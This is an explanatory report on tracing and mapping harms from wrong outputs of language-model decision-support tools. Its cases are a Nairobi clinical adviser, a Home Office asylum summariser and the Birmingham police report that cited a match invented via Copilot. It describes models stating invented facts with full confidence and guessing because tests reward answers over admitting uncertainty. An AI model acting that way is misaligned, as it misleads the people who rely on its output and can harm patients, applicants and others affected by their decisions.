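# Assessing downstream harms from incorrect outputs of language-model decision-support systems

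## What is assessed, and for whom

A language-model decision-support system is software that produces text to inform a decision by a person or an organisation. The text may be advice, a summary, a search result or a draft, and it comes from a large language model, a program that generates writing after training on enormous amounts of it. A human keeps the authority to decide. Downstream harm is harm caused by decisions or actions that people take because of incorrect text. It may affect people who have never used the system or don't know that it exists. Assessing this harm means finding out how it happens, whom it affects and how severe it is, so that someone can decide whether the system should be in use.

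### Three examples

In 2024, clinicians at 16 outpatient clinics in and around Nairobi could press a button in the electronic patient record to get a second opinion from OpenAI's model GPT-4o. The button sent the model the notes from the visit, without identifying details, and feedback on diagnosis, tests and treatment appeared in a text box. The clinicians were mostly clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians, and they were free to ignore the advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, counted 36,670 consultations with the tool in three months, a little under half of the total.

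The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, for the caseworkers who decide whether to grant protection. *AI in Asylum Decisions*, by the digital-rights campaign group Open Rights Group, reports that the tool runs on GPT-4o and that the Home Office rolled it out fully in April 2026.

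An ordinary chatbot can become decision support without being installed for that purpose. In October 2025 West Midlands Police wrote a report on whether supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should attend a football match in Birmingham. The report was for a safety advisory group, a local panel that advises on public events. It cited a match against West Ham United in November 2023 as Maccabi's most recent in Britain, but that match never took place. The chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026), reports in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that one interviewee traced the statement to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

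### Why fluent text can be false

A language model builds its answer piece by piece, predicting what is likely to come next, and this process does not itself check claims against the world. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026) explain in *A practical risk framework for large language model use* that the same mechanism produces accurate and invented content with equal confidence, so readers can't tell from the prose which is which. Most current assistants can also search the web or retrieve documents, which helps, but they can misstate what a source says, so somebody still has to check the answer.

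*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) explains more exactly where the falsehoods come from. A model can learn facts that follow a pattern, like spelling, but some facts are arbitrary, like a stranger's birthday. For arbitrary facts, the paper proves in a simplified setting that the error rate after initial training is at least roughly the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because those appear many times in the training text.

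Later training reduces these errors, but the usual tests reward guessing because they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. On a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of its answers wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. This is a problem for decision support, because a case file consists largely of one-off facts. A chatbot without search has only its training to draw on for these facts, whereas a summariser receives the file as input.

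Newer models make fewer errors, but the improvement is uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 elementary tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure, which required four correct answers out of four on each of four near-identical versions of a task, sixteen in all. These figures overstate how often the models fail at easy work in general, since the exam includes only tasks that at least one model got wrong during drafting, and 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception. The stricter measure is still closer to what a service needs when it handles similar cases all day.

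### From output to outcome

A wrong output can harm people through a chain of five steps: the system produces an *output*, a *reader* takes it in, someone makes a *decision*, the decision leads to an *action*, and the action has an *outcome* for a person or group.

| Step | Clinic adviser | Asylum summariser | Chatbot for a police report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Advice on a patient's notes | Summary of an interview | Claim about an earlier match |
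| Reader | Clinical officer | Caseworker | Police, then the advisory group |
| Decision | Diagnosis and treatment plan | Grant or refuse protection | Advice on tickets for visiting fans |
| Action | Prescription, test or referral | Protection, or steps towards removal | Club withholds the tickets |
| Outcome | Patient recovers or gets worse | Person is safe, or returns to danger | Supporters cannot attend |

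Separating the steps avoids confusing different measures of harm. In the Kenyan clinics, a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of the system's responses (8%). In 67 of those cases (5% of all consultations), the clinician's final notes reflected the bad advice at least in part; in the other 48, the clinician did not act on it. The notes record the clinician's decision but don't show whether the patient then took any prescribed drug. Follow-up reviews found no resulting injury to any patient.

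The Birmingham case involved both a false output and a disputed decision, but this does not prove that one caused the other. The false output, a non-existent match, appears in a police report of 24 October 2025. The advisory group had already advised on 16 October that the visitors' tickets be cut to zero.

An error rate counts incorrect outputs but does not measure the harm that follows from them. In one of the Kenyan records, a clinician had written "FGC", short for "fair general condition", and the system read it as "female genital circumcision". The person reading the advice had just seen the patient and could immediately dismiss the error. Suppose the same note is in an asylum file, and a summariser tells the caseworker that the applicant has undergone female genital circumcision. The caseworker, who cannot examine her, asks her about it. She denies it, and the caseworker records that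 her account contradicts her medical history. A refusal on that ground could return her to the danger she fled.

The sentence is equally false in both places, so a test that counts false sentences would score the two cases the same. Kalai and colleagues similarly rank a made-up acronym as less harmful than a wrong elevator capacity limit. That is usually right, but the asylum example suggests that even a made-up acronym can do serious harm when the reader has no way of noticing the error.

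### Kinds of incorrect output

An output can be incorrect without containing a false statement. An *error of commission* states or recommends something wrong, such as the misread abbreviation or a drug that the patient should not have. An *error of omission* leaves out something that mattered. In a case described by Agweyu and colleagues, the system failed to suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen. Every sentence of such advice could be correct even if the patient had an ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal.

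Omissions are a large part of the problem, at least in medicine. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of models on clinical consultations, reports potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and most of these errors were omissions. The test also scored a hypothetical adviser that recommended nothing, which had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, all of it through omission. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of clinical AI over successive decisions in a patient's care, also ranks omitted actions first among the types of failure and reports that potential harm increased closer to the decision to send the patient home.

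Omissions from a summary are also harder to spot than incorrect statements. A reader can check a statement against the file, but must already know what the file contains to notice that something is missing, and summaries are meant to save people some of that reading.

*Misleading presentation* covers text whose statements are accurate but whose arrangement gives the reader a false impression. For example, a summary might open with a contradiction between two dates and leave the applicant's satisfactory explanation to the last line. Tone can also mislead, as when a model hedges a well-supported claim or states a weakly supported one flatly. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) observe in *LAAF*, a review of research on who is accountable for language-model errors, that models sometimes hedge, but that their tone does not reliably reflect the evidence behind an answer.

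These kinds overlap in practice, and published figures often combine them. The Home Office found that 9% of its summaries were inaccurate or missing information. That figure covers two faults that a caseworker would have to catch in different ways.

### Hazard, harm, severity and likelihood

A *hazard* is something that could cause harm, and *harm* is the damage itself. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (Viana, Erickson and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 36 graduate students about their use of language models, instead uses "harm" for output that could do tangible damage if someone acted on it. It includes one student's account of being advised to sterilise live frogs with ethanol, which would have killed them. In risk assessment, that advice would be classed as a hazard and only the frogs' deaths as harm.

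Raters can disagree about which answers are harmful when one judges the text and the other judges its consequences. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), a study of medical language models answering in Hausa, a West African language, two raters marked which answers were harmful. They agreed 82.8% of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly, was only 0.22. Nearly all the disputes concerned garbled or evasive answers to medical emergencies. One rater judged the content of the text, while the other considered what would happen to a person who needed urgent guidance and got none. The researchers decided to judge by consequence, so an answer that fails to convey the urgent action counts as harmful, while gibberish outside an emergency does not. That seems the right choice for assessing downstream harm, but they had to make it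 after the rating had started because their instructions did not cover the question.

*Severity* is how bad the harm would be if someone acted on the output, graded on a stated scale. *Likelihood* is how probable that harm is. A harm can rate high on one and low on the other. The Kenyan panel rated both for the safety problems it saw in 547 of the clinicians' own notes, as they stood before the system gave any advice. It judged the potential harm severe or life-threatening in 137 records and certain to occur in only 42, so in at least 95 records it considered the potential harm grave but not certain to occur.

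*Risk* combines the likelihood and severity of harm. A *safeguard* is any check that can stop an incorrect output before it causes harm, such as a pharmacist questioning a dose. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

### Testing a model, assessing a use, approving it

Testing a model means giving it inputs and scoring its outputs. An *impact assessment* is a documented study of whom a system could affect and how, made to inform a decision about its use. *Approval*, or authorisation, is the decision by a regulator or an accountable official to permit the use and accept the residual risk.

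Test scores for a model cannot replace an assessment of the harm its errors could cause. GPT-4o, for example, advised on coughs in Nairobi and summarises accounts of persecution in Britain. The same scores could describe it in both jobs, but the readers, the safeguards and the people at risk are entirely different. Published scores may also be for a different model from the one in use. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 systems, and GPT-4o was not among them. Standard tests also leave out what happens after the model produces an output. Chaturvedi and colleagues list eight public resources for evaluating language models, which all measure properties of outputs rather than whether human oversight works.

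Good outputs do not guarantee better outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a Kenyan AI adviser and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts rated 918 of 1,000 outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, all from consultations in which the system had raised its most serious alert. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the adviser and 2.0% without. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure with the adviser were 0.77 times those without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which is compatible with a modest benefit or none. The trial was too small to provide much evidence about rare, severe harm.

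The asylum summariser went through roughly all three stages. Technical specialists checked every summary for accuracy before it was used in the pilot. The ministry then compared caseworkers who had the tool with caseworkers who did not, and quality reviewers upheld a similar proportion of decisions in each group. In its evaluation, the ministry recommended fixing the tool's limitations before a full rollout and monitoring it afterwards. However, the specialists had already removed the faulty 9% of summaries, so the comparison cannot show what caseworkers do with a wrong summary, which is the most important thing to find out when assessing harm.

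In April 2026, the responsible minister answered a parliamentary question about how the ministry kept faulty summaries from caseworkers, saying that the tool is only an aid and that decision-makers must read all the evidence (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). That rule is a safeguard only to the extent that caseworkers follow it. The pilot group spent 23 minutes less per case on transcripts, and automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough independent checking, is a well-known reason people fail to follow such rules.

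### The parties

The *developer* builds the system, and the *deployer* puts it into use on real cases. The *user* reads the output. The *affected person* bears the consequences, and the *approving official* or *regulator* decides whether the use may go ahead. An impact assessment is written for the approver but is mostly about the affected person, who seldom sees the output and so can rarely point out errors in it.

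In practice, the five roles can be divided or combined. Chaturvedi and colleagues divide the developer's role among the company that trains the model, anyone who adapts it to a field, and whoever builds the application around it. They conclude that no single party has a complete view of how the system behaves. For example, OpenAI does not see what happens to a patient at the clinic in Nairobi, and the clinic cannot inspect how OpenAI trained the model. The Home Office, by contrast, holds several roles, since it evaluated the summariser, rolled it out and employs the caseworkers who read its summaries.

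Sometimes no one approves the use of a system. The chief constable of West Midlands Police told both the inspectors and a parliamentary committee that the force had not used AI to prepare its report on the match. If the interviewee who blamed Copilot was right, the chief constable did not know it had been used and so had not approved it.

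## Tracing a wrong output through a decision already made

To trace an error, an investigator starts with one false statement and one decision, then finds out whether and when the statement reached the people who decided, and what other information they had. The Birmingham match is a good case to learn from because much of the record is public. Cooke and his inspectors collected about 200 documents, held 20 interviews and watched recordings of the advisory group's meetings, and a committee of MPs ran its own inquiry.

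The dates don't support the popular explanation that an AI error caused the ban, at least not in so simple a form. The chief constable withdrew his denial in January 2026, when he wrote to the MPs that the non-existent West Ham match "arose as result of a use of Microsoft Co Pilot". PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament*, which quotes his letter, ran under a headline about a decision "based on AI making stuff up". The headline of Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* put the error "behind" the ban.

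### The order of events

West Midlands Police at first planned for Maccabi's supporters to attend. As is usual before an international match, the force consulted police who had dealt with the visiting fans before, in this case Dutch commanders who had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024, where there was significant disorder. After speaking to them and reading official Dutch reports, the force changed its mind. The *gold commander*, who sets the strategy for an operation, and the *silver commander*, who plans how to carry it out, then made most of the force's case to the advisory group.

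| Date (2025) | Event | Known errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October | Video call with Dutch police | Accounts of the call conflict |
| 7 October | Oral briefing to the advisory group | One, on the number of flags burned |
| 10 October | Gold commander's letter to the group's chair | Several about Amsterdam |
| 16 October | Second oral briefing; the group advises cutting visitors' tickets to zero | None of those in the letter |
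| 24 October | Silver commander's written report to the group | Errors from the letter, new ones, and the invented match |
| 6 November | The match takes place without Maccabi fans | |

The written report with the invented match came eight days after the group's advice. The chair had asked for it after heavy public criticism of the ban, and said that the group would rely on it for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The group could in principle have changed its mind, but the ban stayed. The original advice and the reconsideration are therefore separate decisions, and an error may have affected one without the other. The IOPC, the body that investigates police misconduct, described the briefing of 24 October as having "underpinned the decision to ban". The briefing could have underpinned the reconsideration, but not the advice, which the group had already given on 16 October.

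The Home Affairs Committee's report, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), cites confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam also came from a query to Copilot. This finding matters more than the match. The committee found that some of the information in the gold commander's letter of 10 October came from an AI search, and that letter went to the chair six days before the group decided. In it, the commander wrote that the Dutch had deployed 2,000 police, that "people were thrown into the river" and that the disorder was "targeted towards Muslim communities". The committee does not identify which of these claims came from the search. The figure of 2,000 may well have come from elsewhere, since the force's own records of its call with the Dutch police contain roughly the same number.

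### But for, and contribution

Under the *but-for* test, an error caused a decision if, all else being equal, the decision would have been different without the error. Courts often start from this test, and it is close to what people ordinarily mean by "caused". It gives odd results when a decision has more than one sufficient reason. Suppose a caseworker refuses an asylum claim on two grounds, either of which would have been enough, and a summariser invented one of them. She would have refused anyway, so the invention was not a but-for cause. If the other ground is also false, it isn't a but-for cause either, for the same reason. Neither error then counts as a cause, even though the refusal rested entirely on the two of them.

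The *contribution* test works better in such cases. An error contributed to a decision if it reached the people deciding before they decided, and they gave it some weight in favour of what they chose. Contribution is easier to establish but is a weaker finding, because the decision might have gone the same way without the error, in which case preventing the error would not have prevented any harm. An investigator should therefore report both results and not present an error that only contributed to a decision as the reason for it.

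As far as the advisory group is concerned, the invented match fails both tests for the advice of 16 October. Neither oral briefing contained it, and it isn't among the claims that Cooke or the MPs report from the letter. The commanders could have known of it earlier. Cooke says the inaccuracies would have been in their minds when they chose what to recommend, but whether that includes the match depends on when somebody ran the search. Even so, the sentence he quotes from the police report gives only an opponent, a competition and a date, with no mention of disorder, so it is hard to see how it could have persuaded anyone to exclude the fans.

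The sentence about the match did reach the group in time for the reconsideration on 24 October, which meets the first condition for contribution. Whether any member gave it weight is unknown. It almost certainly fails the but-for test here as well, because deleting it would leave both the true and false parts of the remaining police case in place.

The Amsterdam claims are harder to judge. The gold commander wrote his letter because the chair had asked on 9 October for a "slightly more clear rationale" for excluding away fans, so at least the chair received the false claims as part of that rationale. The Home Affairs Committee, drawing on a review of the operation by the UK Football Policing Unit, also calls the force's assessment of Amsterdam the "tipping point" in the decision. However, the officers who briefed the group on 16 October did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies. The false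 account of Amsterdam probably contributed to the ban. The part of it that came from Copilot plausibly contributed too, but this has not been shown.

That part was probably not a but-for cause. The chair's request shows that the force already preferred to have no away fans. The gold commander wrote the letter to defend that preference, so the letter cannot have created it. The Football Policing Unit had also told the Home Office on 8 October that its "working assumption" was a match without away fans. The Copilot search could still have shaped the preference if someone ran it early enough. Even then, the force had other grounds, some of them sound. It had high-confidence intelligence that people in some local communities were calling on others to "arm themselves", and it had dealt with serious disorder by fans of the Polish club Legia Warsaw in 2023. The Dutch police confirm that they said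 they would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again, although they blamed locals as well as the visitors.

The evidence does not show whether the group would have decided differently if the force had described Amsterdam accurately from the start, with none of the errors that people or software introduced. An accurate account would still have included real violence by some Maccabi fans, but much less of it, and the force had first planned to let the fans come. An assessor cannot rerun a single decision without the errors, but where a system handles many similar cases, the assessor can compare them with a baseline.

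*Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* (Harris, 2026) shows how easily the two tests get mixed up. The headline makes a but-for claim, while the story's opening sentence more carefully says that Copilot led to "more inaccurate evidence" in the police case for a ban. The evidence supports only the opening sentence.

### Seven other inaccuracies

Cooke lists seven inaccuracies in the written report besides the match, all of them about Amsterdam:

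- The report put the number of Dutch officers deployed at 5,000. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that it was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a different match, in Paris.
- Maccabi fans had supposedly thrown "innocent members of the public into the river". The Dutch police knew of one person thrown into a canal, who was a Maccabi supporter, and the culprits were apparently pro-Palestinian.
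- "Serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers" went back to a single report of an assault on one driver.
- The "several" injured police officers were one officer with hearing loss.
- The claim that more than 200 fans had links to the Israeli military merged several sources and presented the result as fact.
- Fans had targeted Muslims and pro-Palestinians as individuals, but not, as the report had it, Muslim communities.
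- The report exaggerated how many Palestinian flags they had torn down.

All seven errors make the disorder look bigger or the Maccabi fans more dangerous. Unrelated errors would be unlikely to all exaggerate in the same direction. Cooke attributes the pattern to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and accept evidence for existing beliefs. For example, the Home Secretary told MPs that the force spoke to the Dutch police but not to police in Greece, Ukraine or Denmark, where Maccabi had played more recently and more peacefully (Commons record, Parallel Parliament, 2026).

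Confirmation bias and automation bias can be hard to tell apart in a case like this. An officer may be sceptical of chatbots in general and still keep an answer that fits the case he is making. He may also have asked a leading question, so that some of the slant came from his prompt. The record does show that removing Copilot would not have fixed the report. The match and some of the Amsterdam claims would have gone, but the figure of 5,000 officers would probably have stayed. The chief constable told MPs that this figure was a "professional assumption", and it looks like an ordinary human mix-up between Amsterdam and Paris.

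### Where the safeguards failed

The force already had the information it needed to catch the worst of these errors. During the planning, its officers had assessed official Dutch reports confirming that the person in the canal was a Maccabi supporter. Anyone could have looked up the West Ham match.

Some of the material in the written report never went through the force's dedicated intelligence structure, and the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing it. Cooke concludes that the force did not properly validate what it relied on. Intelligence staff would not necessarily have caught the errors. In a letter published by UK Parliament, the force says its own Intelligence Manager used Copilot to research Maccabi's last match in Britain. The IOPC is investigating an allegation that a staff member who compiled intelligence took inaccurate information from AI searches and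 then did nothing to keep it out of briefings. A specialist unit protects against this kind of error only if someone in it opens the source, and a claim from a colleague in intelligence may even get less scrutiny than one from a stranger.

Poor records removed another check. Nobody recorded the video call with the Dutch police, and the officer who took part threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email. The inspectors could not establish what the Dutch had said or how he had understood it, so for some claims nobody can now tell whether he misheard the Dutch or somebody added the claim later, with or without Copilot.

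The advisory group was also supposed to be a check. Its chair asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it", but the Home Affairs Committee found that the group accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more afterwards. That request gave the police a chance to strengthen their case, and the number of false claims grew. The Football Policing Unit had completed its review by 21 October, two days before the date of the written report, so the review could not help with that report.

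The last failure was that the official account of where the error came from stayed wrong for more than five weeks after MPs first asked. On 1 December they asked the chief constable whether the West Ham match had come from an AI search. He denied it and blamed "social media scraping". On 6 January he repeated the denial and attributed the match to a Google search. Three days later he learned that it had come from Copilot. The committee accepts that he did not mislead it intentionally, because the use of Copilot was unauthorised and his staff had not told him. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the MPs criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

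### How the errors reached the public

An officer told Cooke's inspectors that the force had drawn its key media messages from the silver commander's written report. Someone also leaked the report to the press. On 21 November the force repeated to MPs its claim that 500 to 600 Maccabi fans had deliberately targeted Muslim communities, and on 1 December the chief constable stood by its account of Amsterdam even though the Dutch police had publicly contradicted it. In a video briefing for officers on duty at the match, the silver commander said that the decisions were "specifically regarding the behaviour of travelling Maccabi fans". The advisory group had weighed several other factors, including the likelihood of protests. Cooke attributes the imbalance in these communications to carelessness rather than deliberate distortion.

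These statements could do harm whether or not the errors caused the ban, because a police force had given the public a false picture of what a group of football supporters did in Amsterdam. The but-for test is much easier to apply here, since without the false claims there would have been no false statements. The damage is harder to measure. The Home Affairs Committee found serious damage to trust in the force, particularly among the local Jewish community, but the force had also failed to consult that community before recommending the ban, and the ban itself caused anger. No one has separated these effects. An investigator who traced the errors only as far as the ban would have missed this kind of harm.

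### The records a tracer needs

Most of the remaining uncertainty in this case comes from a few missing or confidential records. The person using Copilot or the person writing the report could have kept each one in a minute or two.

| Record | What it would settle in the Birmingham case |
|---|---|
| Prompt, with date and time | Whether the question was leading, and whether the search came before the force had made up its mind |
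| Full output, with any links | Whether Copilot invented a claim, misreported a web page, or gave a warning that the user dropped |
| Product, model version and settings | Whether the same fault could affect other searches, and whether Copilot was searching the web |
| Source check | Who compared the claim with an original document, and what they found |
| Editor | Who put the claim into the letter or report, and whether they changed the wording |
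| Every document that reused the claim | Which decisions to reconsider, and whom to send a correction |

The user has to save the output as well as the prompt at the time, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently on two occasions and its maker may replace the model between them. Failing to reproduce an error later therefore proves little. The list of documents that reused a claim takes the most work to keep, because each copy has its own author. In this case the claims passed from a search into a letter or a report, and from there to press officers and to Parliament, and no single person saw the whole route.

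The official follow-up covers part of this. In its April 2026 response, the government promised to explore stronger guidance for advisory groups once further inspections were complete, according to Beyond the Vote's *4th Special Report* (2026). Crabb's *Safety Advisory Groups (SAGs) update* (2026) outlined new guidance the following month. The outline included declarations of political interests and a way to escalate difficult cases, but did not list AI among the significant changes.

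The inspectorate published its final report on 4 September. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the report repeats the finding about Copilot and recommends that chief constables introduce quality checks for any intelligence product made with AI. It also calls for guidance that members of advisory groups should declare their use of AI tools and have a human verify the output. The misconduct investigation was still open in late August. By then, the IOPC had notified the former chief constable, three officers and a staff member that it was examining their conduct. Such notices do not mean that disciplinary proceedings will follow.

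A declaration would have established in October whether anyone had used Copilot, which the force did not admit until January. It would have needed the prompt and output attached to show which of the Amsterdam claims came from the search, and when. Police Professional also reports that the force has barred AI from similar intelligence work. But the search that produced the West Ham match was already unauthorised, and staff who break such a rule have reason to keep no record of what they asked.

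## Mapping in advance where a wrong output could lead

Before a system goes into use, the assessor has to start with errors it might make and trace them to the people they might hurt. The Birmingham inspectors could work backwards because they already knew which statements were false. The assessor's map, usually a few tables and diagrams, shows the routes to harm and the points where someone could block them.

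Suppose a benefits agency plans to have a language model summarise claimants' files. The agency pays a monthly allowance to people who are out of work, and a caseworker may stop it if someone misses two appointments without good reason. One claimant has missed two. A disability report on page 52 of her 70-page file explains that a brain injury has damaged her memory and that the agency should phone her before each appointment. The one-page summary correctly lists the missed appointments and two letters she did not answer, but omits the report. The caseworker sees no good reason for the missed appointments and stops her allowance.

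### Drawing the map

The assessor first sets the boundary between the system and its surroundings. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) puts inside the boundary whatever the system's designers or operators can at least partly control. Engineers at a nuclear plant can control whether it releases radioactive material, but not the wind. Likewise, the benefits agency can control whether it stops the claimant's payment before anyone has read her medical evidence, but not whether she has savings or a landlord who will wait for the rent.

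By this test, the system includes the model, the post room that scans documents, the software that selects pages for the model, the screen, the caseworker, the supervisor and the payment run. A boundary around the model alone would leave out most of the places where the agency could catch the error. The map should still include harm outside the boundary, because the purpose of the map is to show where that harm could occur.

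The assessor then follows the output outwards with the same few questions each time.

| Question | Benefits summary |
|---|---|
| Who can read it? | Caseworker, supervisor, appeals officer, housing team with access to the file |
| What do they decide? | Whether she had good reason, whether the decision was sound, whether to restore the payment, whether she gets priority housing |
| What do they then do? | Stop the payment, send a letter, reject an appeal, turn down a housing application |
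| Which records does it enter? | Her file, the decision letter, the appeal papers, the housing record |
| Who is affected? | The claimant, her son, the landlord, the sister who lends her money, the charity that helps her appeal |
| How else might people use it? | Pasting it into letters, searching it for signs of fraud, asking the tool for a verdict |

The record system's access settings are a better source for the list of readers than the project team's description, which covers only the readers the team had in mind. Anyone who can open the summary may one day rely on it. To find unintended uses, the assessor can watch caseworkers during a busy week and ask them what they would do with the tool when they are behind. Forbidden uses belong on the map too, because they can still happen, as the unauthorised Copilot search in Birmingham did.

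If developers alone map the possible harms, they are likely to leave some out. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents, systems that let a language model carry out tasks with software tools. The developers were more alert to risks to the product, such as inaccuracy or loss of users' trust, than to harm further downstream. Fifteen described limited responsibility for risks that came from another team's component or fell outside what they saw as their job. One called regulatory matters "not really my concern". All 35 worked for one company, but the division of labour they describe is common enough that a deployer should expect it.

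People who know the work or have lived with its consequences can fill some of the gaps. In *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with ten public-health professionals and ten members of the public about vaccines, opioid addiction and intimate partner violence. The risks they collected included harm to the individual who gets bad information, as well as damage to human care, to the wider supply of information and to accountability for the technology. In the benefits case, for example, claimants might stop sending evidence because nobody seems to read it, or an appeals officer might be unable to find out why the report was missing.

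### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system and works forward to the consequences of their failure. A *failure mode* is a way in which a part or step can fail to do its job, such as a bearing cracking. In the usual procedure, described in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025), the analyst lists what each part is supposed to do, how it could fail, what would cause the failure and what would follow, then scores each failure and proposes remedies.

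The second step needs imagination, and a short checklist helps. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), an analysis of text-to-image software, sorts failures by whether a function does nothing, does too little, does too much or does something unintended. One function of the benefits tool is to report medical evidence. The tool could omit the disability report, mention the report but not the advice to phone, include intimate details the caseworker does not need, or state a diagnosis that appears nowhere in the file.

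The analyst scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D). A high detection score means that people are *unlikely* to notice the failure. Multiplying the scores gives the *risk priority number*:

$$RPN = S \times O \times D$$

Two rows for the benefits tool might look like this:

| Failure | Cause | Effect | Means of detection | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
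| Omits the disability report | Poor scan of page 52 | Agency stops a disabled person's income | Caseworker reads the whole file | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
| Gives the wrong date for an old phone call | Two similar dates in the file | Small mistake in the record | Caseworker checks the call log | 3 | 9 | 9 | 243 |

This method puts the wrong date first, which is absurd. The problem is that ranks give only an order. A severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3, but not necessarily three times as bad, and losing one's income is surely far more than three times as bad as a wrong date in a call log. The agency could just as well label the ten levels of severity 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512. The levels would stay in the same order, but the omitted report would score 256 × 3 × 8 = 6,144 and the wrong date 4 × 9 × 9 = 324, which reverses the priorities even though the tool hasn't changed.

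The occurrence and detection scales have the same defect, though they can distort in the opposite direction. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which applies FMEA to radiotherapy, therefore warns that its scores are ranks assigned by experts, not measured risks. It is safer to keep the three scores in separate columns and review every failure above a chosen severity, whatever the product of its scores.

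Scores should also rest on evidence where there is any. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) provides some for occurrence. Doctors compared 450 model-written notes with transcripts of the consultations, sentence by sentence. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained something the transcript did not support, and 84 of those errors were major, meaning that they could change the diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, the notes wrongly left out 1,712 (3.45%), and 286 of those omissions were major. A smaller share of the omissions was major, but there were still more than three times as many major omissions as major unsupported statements.

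The same experiments show that an occurrence score can quickly go out of date. With one set of instructions, the model made 24 major omissions across 25 consultations. With revised instructions, it made 10. When the model instead had to extract a list of facts before writing the note, it made 47. An agency that changes the prompt or the workflow therefore has to score the failures again.

The detection score should be based on measurements of how many errors caseworkers catch, because checking a file can miss many of them. In *CARE* (2026), a preliminary study with 75 reviews of medical summaries, clinicians working unaided caught 50.4% of omissions. When software flagged sentences that the summary might have missed, the clinicians' own detection rose to 60.3%, and they and the flags together covered 79.0%, with no increase in review time. These clinicians had the task of reviewing summaries,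 and a caseworker with a queue of claims may well do worse.

Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, adapted the method to hospital discharge summaries in Geneva. They used a variant called FMECA, which adds a ranking of failures by how critical they are. Eight experts drew up 14 failure modes and 5-point scales for occurrence, severity and detectability. Reviewers then applied these to 36 summaries that an open model had written from the records of four patients. After a second round, reviewers' agreement was moderate to substantial on which failures were present and good on severity and detectability. They found the framework easy enough to use, rating it 79.2 out of 100 on a standard usability scale. So trained reviewers can fill in such a table fairly consistently, at least for four patients at one hospital. The study did not address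 whether doing so makes patients safer.

Failures of presentation are harder to score. *LLM Forensic Evaluation* (Nias, Aryal and colleagues) collected ratings of 240 model responses to decision-support prompts, including naval scenarios such as whether to engage an approaching ship. On 5-point scales, the responses averaged between 3.4 and 4.2 for plausibility and for giving the reader something to act on, but only 2.43 for showing their assumptions, sources or reasoning. "Recommends an action without showing the basis for it" clearly belongs on a list of failure modes. However, the study is weak evidence of how often this happens, because on some of the scales the raters agreed little more than they would have by chance.

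Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is good at finding many specific faults in the text. Its weakness is that the analyst considers failures one at a time and assumes that people get hurt only when something fails.

### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed in the late 2000s, drops that assumption. One of Leveson and Thomas's examples is the Mars Polar Lander. Engineers knew that its legs would produce false signals when they unfolded, but nobody had put this in the software requirements. The software took the signals for a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, so the spacecraft was lost even though each part had worked as designed.

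An STPA has four steps. First, the analyst names the *losses* people want to avoid and the *hazards*, which here means states of the whole system that could lead to a loss in bad circumstances. In the benefits case, one loss is that a claimant goes without money she is entitled to. A hazard that could lead to this loss is that the agency stops a payment while medical evidence is still unread. The analyst then restates the hazard as a requirement that the agency must not stop a payment until someone has read the medical evidence.

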